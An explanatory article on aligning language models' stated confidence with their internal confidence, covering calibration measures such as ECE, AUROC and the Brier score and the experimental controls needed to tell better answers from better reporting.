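# Aligning a language model's stated confidence: what it does to accuracy, to the reported numbers and to users' trust

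## Stated confidence, internal confidence and being right

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The resulting text can read just as smoothly when it is false as when it is true, so users want some sign of how far to trust an answer. The simplest is a statement of confidence that the model writes itself, such as "I am 80% sure" or "fairly certain". With reliable statements of this kind, a hospital or law firm could act on the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to an expert.

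Researchers check a model's stated confidence against whether its answer is right and against internal signals, such as the probability the network gave to that answer. Confidence alignment is the practice of making the stated confidence match the internal signal, regardless of whether the answer is right. It needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can yet mark. Its value depends on how stated confidence, internal confidence and correctness are related.

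### One question through a model

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its procedure with a multiple-choice question about which element is common in the atmosphere: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) gold, (D) iron or (E) helium. The prompt contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:", so the model's next token should be a letter.

At that point the network has a probability for every token. Suppose, with invented figures, that "B" gets 0.62, lower-case "b" 0.03, "A" 0.28, "E" 0.05, and "C" and "D" 0.01 each. Kumar and colleagues take the most probable spelling of each option and divide the highest of these probabilities by their sum. The result, here 0.62 / 0.97 = 0.64, is the model's internal confidence in B. It doesn't appear in the reply, so the experimenter needs the token probabilities, which many deployed systems do not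 expose.

To measure stated confidence, Kumar and colleagues use a further prompt that repeats the question, the options and the chosen answer, and asks how certain the model is. The model picks one of six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which are scored as 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so "fairly certain" counts as 0.8. Other researchers ask for a percentage or a mark out of ten, and the format matters a good deal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three formats on the same five small models: a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. No two formats correlated above 0.25.

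Correctness is judged from outside the model, by an answer key or a checker, so any claim about calibration inherits the errors of that key or checker. If nitrogen and oxygen are both defensible answers to a multiple-choice question, a key that accepts only one letter will mark the other wrong. Real test sets have the same weakness. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, because a strict text match would have failed too many good answers. When Ghosh and colleagues had people audit 200 automatically graded answers, the people disagreed with the grader on five, all of them correct mathematical answers that it had rejected over their formatting.

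For this question, stated confidence is 0.8, internal confidence is 0.64 and correctness is 1, because nitrogen is the right answer. In practice, stated confidence can be higher or lower than internal confidence. When asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, GPT-4 chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 but rated itself "very certain". When asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99 but rated itself "not certain", which counts as a stated confidence of 0.2.

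### Measures of internal confidence

Answer-token probability, the measure in the example, is simple to use when the whole answer is one token. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, and they often normalise the product for length because it shrinks with every token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists four variants in use, from single-token probability to inverse perplexity. A related measure, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers show the model an answer it has produced and ask whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the network assigns to the option "True", so it is taken from the network's probabilities and not from anything the model writes.

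Self-consistency needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter asks the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. If it comes up seven times out of ten, the confidence is 0.7. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method to get better answers. It reported accuracy gains on arithmetic and commonsense problems and noted that the agreement between answers also serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The agreement rate counts as internal confidence because it reflects the model's whole distribution over answers rather than what the model says about itself.

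Semantic entropy refines this for free text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, start from the fact that a model can hesitate between two wordings of one claim. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to test whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Answers that do so in both directions go into one cluster. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the summed probability of the answers in cluster $c$ to question $x$, semantic entropy is

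$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x).$$

If a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94. The entropy over meanings falls to 0.33, because the two Paris answers count as one with a probability of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for London. High entropy means low confidence, but entropy is not a probability. Some researchers convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does this, mapping zero entropy to a confidence of 1.

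A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input a network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and output. What a probe measures depends on its training labels. Some researchers train probes to predict whether the answer will be right. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual, so it forecasts self-consistency and doesn't directly measure truth. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their models for P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a given question. They trained the whole network along with this output, so P(IK) comes from a model that the training had changed.

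These measures can disagree for reasons other than noise. As the Paris example shows, token probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about fact. Also, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its final answer letter may have a probability close to 1 because the written reasoning has already settled it, while a fresh sample could reach a different letter.

The measures also differ when a model makes the same mistake consistently. If it has learned a common misconception, every sample repeats it, so self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, accept this limit and aim their method at arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. A classifier trained on whether answers were correct could in principle flag such misconceptions as well as arbitrary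 errors. Semantic entropy still did better in their tests, with an average AUROC (a score for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for a classifier on hidden activations and 0.70 for P(True). They infer that arbitrary errors are a main category of mistake. The classifier also got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

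A probe's predictions may reflect the question rather than the model's internal state. Ghosh and colleagues compared each probe, at the earliest layer where it became informative, with a classifier given only the words of the prompt. The probe did no better than the classifier in nine of eleven factual-recall settings.

"Internal confidence" has no single value, so anyone who trains a model to report it has to choose a version first. Researchers have reached conflicting answers even on the simpler question of whether stated or token confidence is the better guide to whether an answer is right, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* traces part of the conflict to how they set up the comparison.

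### Alignment, calibration and accuracy

The stated confidence on question $i$ is $s_i$, the internal confidence is $c_i$, and the outcome is $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Confidence alignment relates $s$ to $c$. Kumar and colleagues measure it with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of $s_i$ and $c_i$ among $n$ questions. (The formula is exact only without ties, and a six-step scale produces many.) One can also ask how close the numbers are, with the mean gap $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - c_i|$. The two tests come apart easily. A model that always states 20 points more than its internal confidence has a perfect rank correlation and a gap of 0.2. A model whose stated and internal values both sit near 0.95 on every question has a tiny gap, although neither number tells one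 question from another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, therefore report association and closeness separately; over their 30 models the average correlation on individual questions was only 0.135. They also keep the word "calibration" for comparisons with correctness, a useful habit that not every paper shares.

Calibration relates either kind of confidence to $y$. In the definition that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, adopt, a confidence $p$ is perfectly calibrated if

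$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Answer accuracy is simply the share of all questions answered correctly, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$. Confidence does not enter into it.

A model's stated confidence can match its internal confidence exactly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its answer token has a probability of 0.95, it writes "95%", and 30 of the answers are right. On the other 50 the probability is 0.75, it writes "75%", and 20 are right. Both stated and internal confidence are 35 points too high in each group. A user who reads "95%" sees the model's actual token probability, but the answer is wrong two times in five. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to state their own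 token probabilities, and acknowledges that it is most useful where internal confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence.

### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a single number on miscalibration. The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the differences, weighted by the number $n_k$ of answers in each bin:

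$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_k) - \text{conf}(b_k)\bigr|.$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use bins of equal width. The choice of bins can affect the ECE. When Ghosh and colleagues went from fifteen equal-width bins to ten, the ECE of their probe fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data.

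AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr),$$

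where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Only the order of the confidences counts, so halving every number leaves AUROC unchanged. (The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' tables is something else, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.)

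The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best for a forecaster who reports the true probability. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, and that is smallest at $p = q$. ECE has no such property. The imagined model shows how the measures respond when only the reported numbers change:

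| What the model writes | Accuracy | Mean gap to internal confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75%, its internal confidence | 50% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 60% and 40%, the true share right in each group | 50% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 50% every time | 50% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last row shows a well-known limitation of ECE. A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those confidences don't help users decide which answers to check.

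Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.033 with ten bins, against 0.068 for agreement between samples, because it stayed near the base rate. The Brier score combines a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for "resolution" (how far the accuracy in the bins spreads around the average) and a constant for the difficulty of the questions. Agreement between samples had higher resolution than stated confidence, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better (lower) Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large systems, but a model of any size can get a low ECE by keeping its stated confidence near its average accuracy.

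### Where the idea came from

Research on calibration in language models first focused on token probabilities. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions, which they called "verbalized probability". The training target was GPT-3's own accuracy on each type of question. This was a rough label, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model. They trained the model on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probability (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probability did better, with 0.104 compared with 0.155. They also pointed out that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person,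 without reporting anything about its own state, a possibility that calibration scores cannot rule out.

Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models' internal confidence. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, assigned well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options, but calibration was worse when one option was "none of the above". Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours responses that people prefer, looked badly calibrated until the researchers flattened their probabilities with a single fixed adjustment.

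Tian and colleagues argued for asking models how confident they are. They found that the stated confidence of RLHF models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 was often better calibrated than the models' probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for a stated percentage and 0.140 for the probability. Most of these systems did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples, which means they were comparing stated confidence with self-consistency. There were also exceptions, such as the first Claude model, which was less well calibrated on science exam questions when it stated a percentage. Where stated confidence is better calibrated, though, pulling it towards the internal signal would make calibration worse.

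In 2024, Kumar and colleagues studied the relation between stated and internal confidence in its own right, which they called "confidence-probability alignment". Across five multiple-choice datasets, the rank correlation between the two was about zero for the original GPT-3, between 0.25 and 0.40 for a later version trained with RLHF, and between 0.35 and 0.47 for GPT-4. For two small open models it was between −0.14 and 0.15, and these models sometimes failed to choose any of the phrases they were offered.

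There are two reasons to be cautious about that study. Kumar and colleagues asked the model about "a language model's" answer, as if another system had produced it. They chose this wording to reduce the model's bias towards its own output, but it arguably means that the model is reviewing another system's work rather than reporting on itself. They also say their full prompt design gave the highest alignment. It did on two of the five datasets, but its average across all five was 0.31, the same as for a plain request for a number from 1 to 100.

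### What training could change

If a developer trains the imagined model and its ECE falls, the reason may be that its answers improved. Suppose the model still writes 95% and 75% but now gets 40 and 30 right in the two groups of fifty. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15, although the model reports its confidence exactly as before. Lin and colleagues held GPT-3's answers fixed for this reason, and noted that calibration training can in general affect accuracy too.

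The model may instead have become better at telling its errors from its successes, which is what researchers usually mean by knowledge of one's own errors. It might still get 50 questions right, but now give 90% confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 are right. Its accuracy would be unchanged, while its AUROC would have risen from 0.60 to 0.90.

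Training may instead have improved only the reporting. In the simplest case, the model writes 60% and 40% where it used to write 95% and 75%, and ECE falls to zero while accuracy and AUROC do not change. Better reporting can also raise the AUROC of the stated figure if the network already carried information that its output left out. Such information seems to exist. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites linear probes that reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters is close to chance. A model that learned to report what such a probe reads would be more useful to the person asking, even though it had gained no new information about its errors.

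## How to tell better answers from better reporting

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 95% confidence every time. Its confidence is 35 points above its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.35. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.3625, the average over all 100 answers of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each wrong one.

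After training, the model gives the same answers but states 60% every time. ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, while AUROC stays at 0.5.

A more successful training run might lead the model to state 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Accuracy is still 60% and ECE is still 0, but the Brier score is now 0.15. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs for computing the AUROC. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the same confidence in 750 and the lower in 75. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the same quantity in terms of a threshold. A user who accepts only answers given at 90% accepts 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. The AUROC is the area under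 the curve that these two percentages trace as the threshold moves.

If training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% but the model still states 95% confidence every time, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.35 to 0.25 and its Brier score falls from 0.3625 to 0.2725.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which makes these cases easier to tell apart. His method groups answers by their stated confidence. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, all with confidence $p_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of them are correct. The fraction correct over all answers is $\bar a$. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) sets out the two-step derivation in terms of variances.

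Within a group, the confidence is constant and the outcomes are ones and zeros with mean $a_k$. The mean squared difference between a constant and a set of numbers is the squared distance to their mean plus their variance, and the variance of these ones and zeros is $a_k(1-a_k)$. So

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}(p_k - y_i)^2 = (p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

The Brier score is the average of this over the groups, weighted by size. For the last term, the law of total variance says that the variance of all outcomes, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. Replacing the within-group variance accordingly gives

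$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a squared version of ECE, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. The table applies the split to the cases above and to one more model. That model states 95% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 85% on another 50 and gets 15 right.

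| Right answers and stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, always 95% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| 60 right, always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60 right, 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 60 right, 95% or 85% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.1525 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.3025 |
| 70 right, always 95% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

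The Brier score falls by 0.09 when the model switches from always stating 60% to stating either 90% or 30%, entirely because resolution rises. It also falls by 0.09 when the model that always states 95% goes from 60 right answers to 70. Of that second drop, 0.06 comes from reliability and 0.03 from uncertainty, while resolution stays at zero. A researcher can't distinguish these two improvements from the Brier score alone.

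The uncertainty term is also the Brier score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses it as a benchmark and counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. The model that states 95% or 85% fails this test because its Brier score is 0.3025, which is worse than the 0.24 of a model that always states 60%. It fails even though its AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for the constant model.

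Resolution doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls as stated confidence increases. If a model stated 30% on the questions it mostly gets right and 90% on those it mostly gets wrong, its resolution would still be 0.09, but its AUROC would be 0.19.

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if every answer in a group has the same confidence. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) show that groups with a range of values need two more terms, one for the variance of the forecasts within a group and one for their covariance with the outcomes. In their example of sea surface temperature forecasts, the original three terms overshot the true score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few groups. This affects comparisons between stated and internal confidence, because models tend to write a few round numbers while token probabilities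 rarely repeat. Training can also change how many values a model uses. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini wrote 81 distinct confidence values on TriviaQA after training on slightly noisy targets, and 12 after training without the noise. Discrimination hardly differed in the study's combined results (AUC 0.76 with noise, 0.77 without).

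### What rescaling leaves unchanged

A rescaling replaces each stated confidence $p$ with $g(p)$ for some fixed function $g$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, the confidences stay in the same order, and two rescaled values tie exactly when the originals did. AUROC depends on the confidences only through their order and ties, so it doesn't change. The resolution and uncertainty terms of the Brier score don't change either, because each group contains the same answers as before under a new label. Only the reliability term can change.

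Accuracy stays the same too, as long as nobody uses the confidence to choose between answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it generates.

For the model that states 95% or 85%, a two-entry lookup that changes 95% to 90% and 85% to 30% lowers ECE from 0.30 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.3025 to 0.15, which is as good as the best training result in the table. No such rule can match that result for the model that always states 95%, because a function can't turn one input into two outputs. A strictly increasing rescaling can lower ECE and the Brier score but can't change AUROC, so of the three, only an improvement in AUROC is evidence of something beyond such a rescaling.

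Some standard recalibration methods are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, can merge neighbouring values into ties. Replacing each stated value with the share of correct answers at that value can reverse the order, and would raise the AUROC of the model with inverted confidence from 0.19 to 0.81. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens token probabilities with one constant, can reorder questions that have more than two options, because the top option's new probability depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others.

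Researchers disagree about how much weight AUROC deserves. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because models often state confidence on a distorted scale, which would dominate ECE or the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider it less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. AUROC is the better test of whether a model gives its correct answers higher confidence than its errors, but someone who reads "90%" and acts on it also needs calibration. AUROC is also a poor training target on its own. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, note that it need not be a proper score, so a model can maximise it without stating the true probability.

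Even a real gain in AUROC may come from telling easy questions from hard ones rather than from judging individual answers. Suppose the 50 questions with 45 right answers are all trivia and the other 50 are all long multiplication. A model that writes 90% after every trivia answer and 30% after every multiplication has an AUROC of 0.81, yet within each subject its AUROC is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds a milder form of this effect in token-level measures of certainty. For one measure, the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one was 0.801 when the two came from different questions and 0.583 when they were attempts at the same question. The usual pooled figure was 0.799, close to the first, because on average 99% of the pairs came from different questions. To test whether a model can judge a particular answer, a researcher should compare several attempts at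 one question, or at least answers to questions from one subject.

### Holding the answers and the prompt fixed

The most direct way to rule out better answers as the explanation is to test both models' confidence on the same answers, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. The researcher collects and marks the untrained model's answers once, then asks both the untrained and the trained model for their confidence in each one. Accuracy and the uncertainty term are then the same for both models, so any change in ECE, AUROC or the Brier score comes from the stated confidence.

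Without this control, a model can score better on measures of confidence because its answers have got worse. Suppose further training makes the model that states 90% or 30% fail the 15 questions it used to get right at 30%, while every stated confidence stays the same. Accuracy drops from 60% to 45%, but AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.95 and the Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.09, because the low-confidence answers are now all wrong. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) responds to an earlier argument of this kind against AUROC by objecting that a classifier's confidence would change if its prediction did. It also reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 484 models. That makes the effect unlikely as a general trend among separately built models. The effect could still occur in one model before and after training, and freezing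 the answers rules that out.

One drawback of frozen answers is that the trained model may be judging text it would no longer write. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. The frozen answer should therefore appear in the same place in the conversation for both models. Results on each model's fresh answers are still worth reporting, since users will see those answers.

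The prompt also has to be the same before and after training, or the wording may account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text in front of their questions. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its association with token probability. In their tests, asking for a confidence number did not change overall accuracy. Some training methods build a special instruction into the prompt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), for instance, asks for a number between 0 and 1, with 0.83 as an example, during both training and evaluation. An untrained model tested without that instruction would be a poor comparison, because it would be answering a different request.

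Replies from the trained and untrained models may not be comparable even when the prompt is the same. *ConfTuner* (2025) reports that a trained LLaMA model sometimes omitted its confidence score or produced repetitive text. If researchers drop unreadable replies and these come mostly from hard questions, the model's accuracy and calibration may both look better than they are. Researchers should therefore report the number of unreadable replies alongside the scores for both models.

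### Baselines from the untrained model

A trained model should also do better than the untrained model with its stated confidence rescaled. To rescale it, the researcher fits an increasing curve that maps the untrained model's stated confidence to its accuracy on one set of graded questions, then applies the curve to another set. If the trained model does no better, a formula with a few parameters could have achieved as much as the training did.

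Siegert shows why this is the right comparison in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. He proves that Murphy's reliability term equals the drop in the Brier score when each forecast is replaced with the observed frequency in its group. For the model that always states 95%, recalibration lowers the score from 0.3625 to 0.24, a drop equal to the 0.1225 in the table. Training has to bring the score below 0.24 to show a gain that rescaling could not provide. The recalibration curve has to be fitted on separate questions to avoid overfitting. If every answer had a slightly different confidence, each would form its own group, and recalibrating on the same questions would give every right answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0, producing a meaningless perfect score.

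Siegert also argues that the overall average is often too weak a reference, and that forecasters should use the best easily available fallback instead. For a language model, that might be its average accuracy in each subject. In the example with trivia and multiplication, this fallback already has a Brier score of 0.15, so the model's stated confidence adds nothing.

The rescaling baseline uses only the original model's written output. To test whether the model's activations contained information that its text left out, the researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that uses those activations to predict which of the original model's answers are right. The probe is trained on the same questions as the confidence training. Suppose the original model stated 95% confidence every time, and its stated confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.81 after training. If a probe on the original model also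 reaches 0.81, the simplest explanation is that training taught the model to report information its activations already contained.

Two papers give some reason to expect this result. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction in models' activations carries well-calibrated information about accuracy, while stated confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04). *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) says that its calibration training does not simply rescale confidence, but also that the signal already exists in the pretrained model. Both can be true, because better reporting alone can improve the order of the stated numbers.

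If the trained model clearly beats the probe, it may have acquired new information, or the probe may have been too weak. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, probes on one untrained model had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read. A trained model with an AUROC of 0.77 would seem to have gained information if compared with the worst of these probes, but not if compared with the best.

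### Training on the wrong numbers

Some effects of fine-tuning don't depend on the confidence targets. The model learns a reply format, for example, and sees more questions of a certain kind. To measure these effects, researchers repeat the training with the same questions, answers and settings but uninformative targets. One version keeps the confidence the model originally wrote in each training example, which shows the effect of the extra training alone. Another shuffles the targets among the questions, so the model can learn the format and the typical values but not how confident to be in each answer.

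Training on shuffled targets can improve some scores. Suppose the model that always stated 95% learns to state 90% or 30% at random, half the time each. About 60% of the answers are right in both groups, so ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.33, while AUROC stays near 0.5. A developer who compared the trained model only with the untrained one might count the lower ECE and Brier score as progress.

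In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the training loss ended near 0.11 whether the targets were real or shuffled, so the model had memorised random numbers as readily as meaningful ones. On new trivia questions, the model trained on real targets had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.501 for the one trained on shuffled targets. The comparison on a second dataset is much weaker evidence, because the parser could read only 66 of the 498 replies from the shuffled version.

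Other studies also use sham treatments. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) fine-tune models with a penalty on changes to their activations outside a few directions associated with ambiguous sentences. This improves confidence estimates more than ordinary fine-tuning or a version that uses random directions, though their main results concern token probabilities rather than stated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards, each with its own target, and tests the effect of swapping the targets. On questions like those in training, a model with 7 billion parameters had a slightly lower ECE and Brier score with the swapped targets, but also a lower AUROC. On three other datasets, the swapped version had a higher ECE. A low ECE on familiar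 questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from the intended target.

### Measuring again after training

Confidence alignment can change its own target, the model's internal confidence, which is a problem that training toward correctness doesn't have. Suppose a model states 95% when its internal confidence is 0.64. If fine-tuning raises the internal confidence to 0.95, the gap closes even though the model still states 95%. Measured against the old internal confidence, the gap is still 0.31. Researchers therefore need to measure internal confidence before and after training, and compare the new statements with each set of values.

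Ordinary fine-tuning can shift these signals considerably. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 internal measures on six models and three tasks, a total of 216 combinations. Its "calibration" score measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). Measures based on token probability tended to become overconfident, and those based on self-consistency underconfident. In one example, a model had a confidence of 0.39 in a correct answer about lightning before fine-tuning and 0.70 in a wrong answer afterwards. The study did not train models to state confidence, but it gives no grounds for assuming that an internal confidence target stays fixed during training.

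Evaluators also need to compare the answers question by question. If ten answers flip from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, accuracy is unchanged, but 20 answers differ and the two AUROCs are no longer computed on the same outcomes. The number of flips also affects how far to trust a gain in accuracy. If a model goes from 60 to 70 right answers on 100 independent questions, the standard error of the ten-point gain is 3 points when ten answers flipped to right and none to wrong, and about 6 points when 25 flipped to right and 15 to wrong. A model that samples its answers will change some of them without any training, so running the untrained model twice shows how many flips to expect by chance.

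*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap to assess differences in AUROC. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the questions and recomputes both AUROCs on each one. For its main comparison, it also set 0.05 in advance as the smallest gap worth interpreting. The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which questions are in the test, but not how much it varies between training runs. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the ordering score dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next. The remedy is to repeat the whole training with several random seeds and a stopping rule chosen beforehand, and to report the flips and scores for every run.

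## How far stated confidence departs from internal confidence, and why

Aligning a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence can help only if the two differ and internal confidence better predicts whether an answer is right. Researchers have ample evidence that they differ. Whether internal confidence is the better predictor depends on the model, the task and the internal signal researchers choose.

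### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On the classification tasks, they measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities summed to 1. On question answering, where an answer can run to several tokens, they measured it with semantic entropy over five sampled responses.

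For classification, they measured the correlation between stated and internal confidence, the distance between the two, and the ECE of stated confidence. They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
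| Distance between them | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The correlation between stated and internal confidence on individual questions averages 0.135 overall, so either one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The tuned models' higher correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but their higher expected calibration error (ECE) almost certainly isn't. Tuned models also often report higher confidence.

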